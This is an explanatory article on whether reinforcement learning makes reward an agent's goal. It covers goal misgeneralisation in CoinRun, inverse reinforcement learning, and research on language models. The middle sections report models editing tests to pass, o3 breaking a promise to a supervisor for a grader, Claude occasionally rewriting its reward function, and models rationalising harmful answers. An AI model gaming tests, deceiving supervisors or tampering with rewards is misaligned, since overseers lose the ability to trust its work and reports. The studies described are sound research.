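Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. A reply in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* argues that even these methods can produce a policy that tracks reward. Suppose there are two slot machines and only the left one pays. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left, and if the machines swap after training, it keeps choosing left forever. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as an input, can learn to switch machines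 after a few wrong choices, even though its parameters are frozen after training.

Suppose, for illustration, that the good machine pays 90% of the time, the bad one pays 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. Each failure to pay multiplies the odds of a swap by nine, so the probability of a swap is 45% after two failures and 88% after three. Such a network therefore has to learn to change machines after the third failure. Its policy uses reward as evidence about what to do next.

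Another reply is that some systems use a reward, or an estimate of it, to choose what to do. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through future moves using estimates of whether it will win, which is what its reward measures. Whether reward is the target therefore depends on the whole system, not just on the algorithm that trained it.

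### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

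*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports figures for a similar experiment. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have learned to "go right", but "go to the end wall" would also explain its behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned from the same rewards but generalised differently,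 so predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is a little surprising, because pursuing the wrong goal barely lowers the average reward. An agent that always goes right would still get 99.1% of the coins in training if it got the coin by luck in 55% of the random levels and succeeded in all the others.

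*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that focus on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best policy. In this example, the average shortfall is 0.9% of the coins, but 45% in the random levels. The paper proves that an ideal version of this training is robust to goal misgeneralisation, while ideal training on the average is not. Existing versions do better than average-based training but sometimes still fail.

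An agent can ignore its reward even when it can observe it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, another player always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a player that went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected repeated penalties, although its past rewards were among its inputs.

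The slot-machine network also received its past rewards, but it needed them because nothing else revealed a swap. The agent with the spheres could succeed throughout training just by following the other player. These two cases suggest that an agent learns to act on reward when the reward provides information that easier clues don't.

### Language models that know about graders

Unlike these game-playing agents, language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner therefore withdraws one of his earlier arguments, which assumed that agents would form their main goals before they knew what reward was. A language model is more like the robot with the third input, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has.

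Turner still defends his main claim, arguing that what people call reward hacking is nearly always a search for unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results into the code, rather than an attempt to raise the reward number for its own sake. He reports that when an Anthropic experiment gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. According to one reply in the same discussion, models such as OpenAI's o3 aim to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, but o3 probably wouldn't short-circuit the reward itself.

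The strongest evidence on this question comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that serves its user and one that serves its grader act identically when the user and the grader want the same thing, so the researchers made the model believe that they wanted different things.

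To test whether a model follows its grader, researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that everyone else shared it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may recognise such a statement as a test.

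One experiment used early and late versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, while others believed the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

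| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read the documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. We would expect this if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

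Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average effect of the grader's supposed preference on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

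These results undermine the view that reinforcement learning produces only habits, at least for some models doing short coding tasks. They don't contradict Turner's narrower claim, because following a grader's preferences is different from seizing control of the score. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. The o3 trend comes from a single training run.

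### What spreads from an exploitable reward?

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to exploit rewards in realistic training environments. Højmark and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that rewarding unintended behaviour can make a model misaligned in situations unlike those it trained on. This misalignment seems to depend partly on the gap between what the designers intended and what they rewarded. "Inoculation prompting", which narrows that gap by telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, reduces the misalignment but doesn't always remove it.

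Some models carry reward hacking from one problem to another much more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise the habit across problems. In further tests, the GPT-OSS models generalised it much more easily.

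Giving a model good values first may not stop it from learning to cheat for reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. They measured cheating on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Training in exploitable environments raised the original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it, but they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training.

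In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%. The models with a constitution did so for 60%, and had roughly caught up by step 120. These models reasoned that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One reason given was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon".

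The reward changed what these models did, so they hadn't kept their original goals intact. But they still cited the rules and looked for exceptions to them, rather than dropping them in favour of reward. A designer who knew only the training reward would not have predicted this.

### Two rewards, one behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is no easier. One reason is *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 2 when the robot is in the kitchen and 0 when it is in the hall. Entering the kitchen then adds 1.8 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 0.2, and leaving subtracts 2. The robot starts in the hall, and when it has cleaned both rooms it stays where it is.

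| Plan | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Return under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall first | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 1, 1.8, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, … | 1.81 |
| Clean the kitchen first | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1.8, 0.8, −2, 1, 0, … | 1.63 |
| Stand still in the hall | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

The robot ranks the plans in the same order under the shaped rewards, though someone who read only those rewards might conclude that it values kitchens. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proved that shaping and multiplying by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. In a particular environment, many more changes may preserve it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set.

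### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These are the reward functions under which the agent's chosen action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

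For example, suppose we see the robot go to the hall whenever it can and stay there. Let each step in the hall earn h and each step in the kitchen earn k. With γ at 0.9, being in the hall is worth 10h under this policy, and being in the kitchen is worth k + 9h. The policy is optimal when

10h ≥ k + 9h

which simplifies to h ≥ k. The behaviour is consistent with rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 500 and 3. It is even consistent with 0 and 0, because a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell therefore had to add a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from the alternatives.

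Observing the agent in other environments narrows down its possible goals. Suppose that in another flat the robot can either go to the bathroom for certain or take a door that leads to the hall or the kitchen with equal probability. We could infer from its choice whether the bathroom's reward is above or below the average of the other two. But we can't detect a difference that never affects the agent's choices in any environment we test. Similarly, in CoinRun, no training level could be used to determine whether the agent was after the coin or the end of the level.

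All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divided an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The robot that always goes to the hall fits at least three such divisions:

| Planner | Reward |
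|---|---|
| Maximises its reward | 1 in the hall, 0 in the kitchen |
| Minimises its reward | −1 in the hall, 0 in the kitchen |
| Goes to the hall regardless of reward | 0 everywhere |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd divisions like the last two can be about as simple as any sensible one. Observers therefore need assumptions about how rational the agent is, which they can't get from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, if someone loses a chess game, we assume she made a mistake, not that she wanted to lose.

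Experiments can rule out some of the alternatives. Abel and Ho describe a psychology test in which researchers move the water in a maze. If a rat stops visiting the old place after very little retraining, it was seeking water. If it keeps going there, it was following a habit. The slot-machine swap is the same kind of test, and so is changing a language model's beliefs about its grader.

No experiment of this kind can distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser with the opposite reward, because the two act identically everywhere. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the agent, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help it, since one of the two robots is getting what it wants and the other is getting the opposite of what it wants.

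### What does "reward maximiser" predict?

If a coding model earned high rewards in training, at least four descriptions of what it learned fit that record, and they predict different behaviour once the situation changes.

| What the model pursues | The grader starts rewarding something the user doesn't want | The model gets a chance to overwrite its score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond habits that once earned reward | It carries on as before | It ignores the chance, unless a habit happens to apply |
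| What the user wants | It sides with the user | It leaves the score alone |
| What the grader approves of | It sides with the grader | It overwrites the score only if it expects the grader to approve |
| The number itself | It sides with the grader | It overwrites the score |

People call all four models reward maximisers because the training that produced them maximised reward. In that sense, calling a model a reward maximiser implies only that it will do well in situations like those in training. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the measure of success that shapes an agent during training from the states that the finished agent tries to bring about. The two can differ completely once training stops, but an agent that keeps learning is still shaped by the first while it pursues the second.

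On the tasks that Højmark and colleagues tested, the late version of o3 often behaved like a model that seeks a grader's approval. There is little evidence so far of any model that tries to overwrite its reward signal. One participant in the discussion of Turner's 2025 post doubted that such a model would matter much, since a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Another replied that this may change if future models keep learning after release. A model that seeks a grader's approval poses a problem even without a reward signal, because nobody knows what it will do when it believes no grader is watching.
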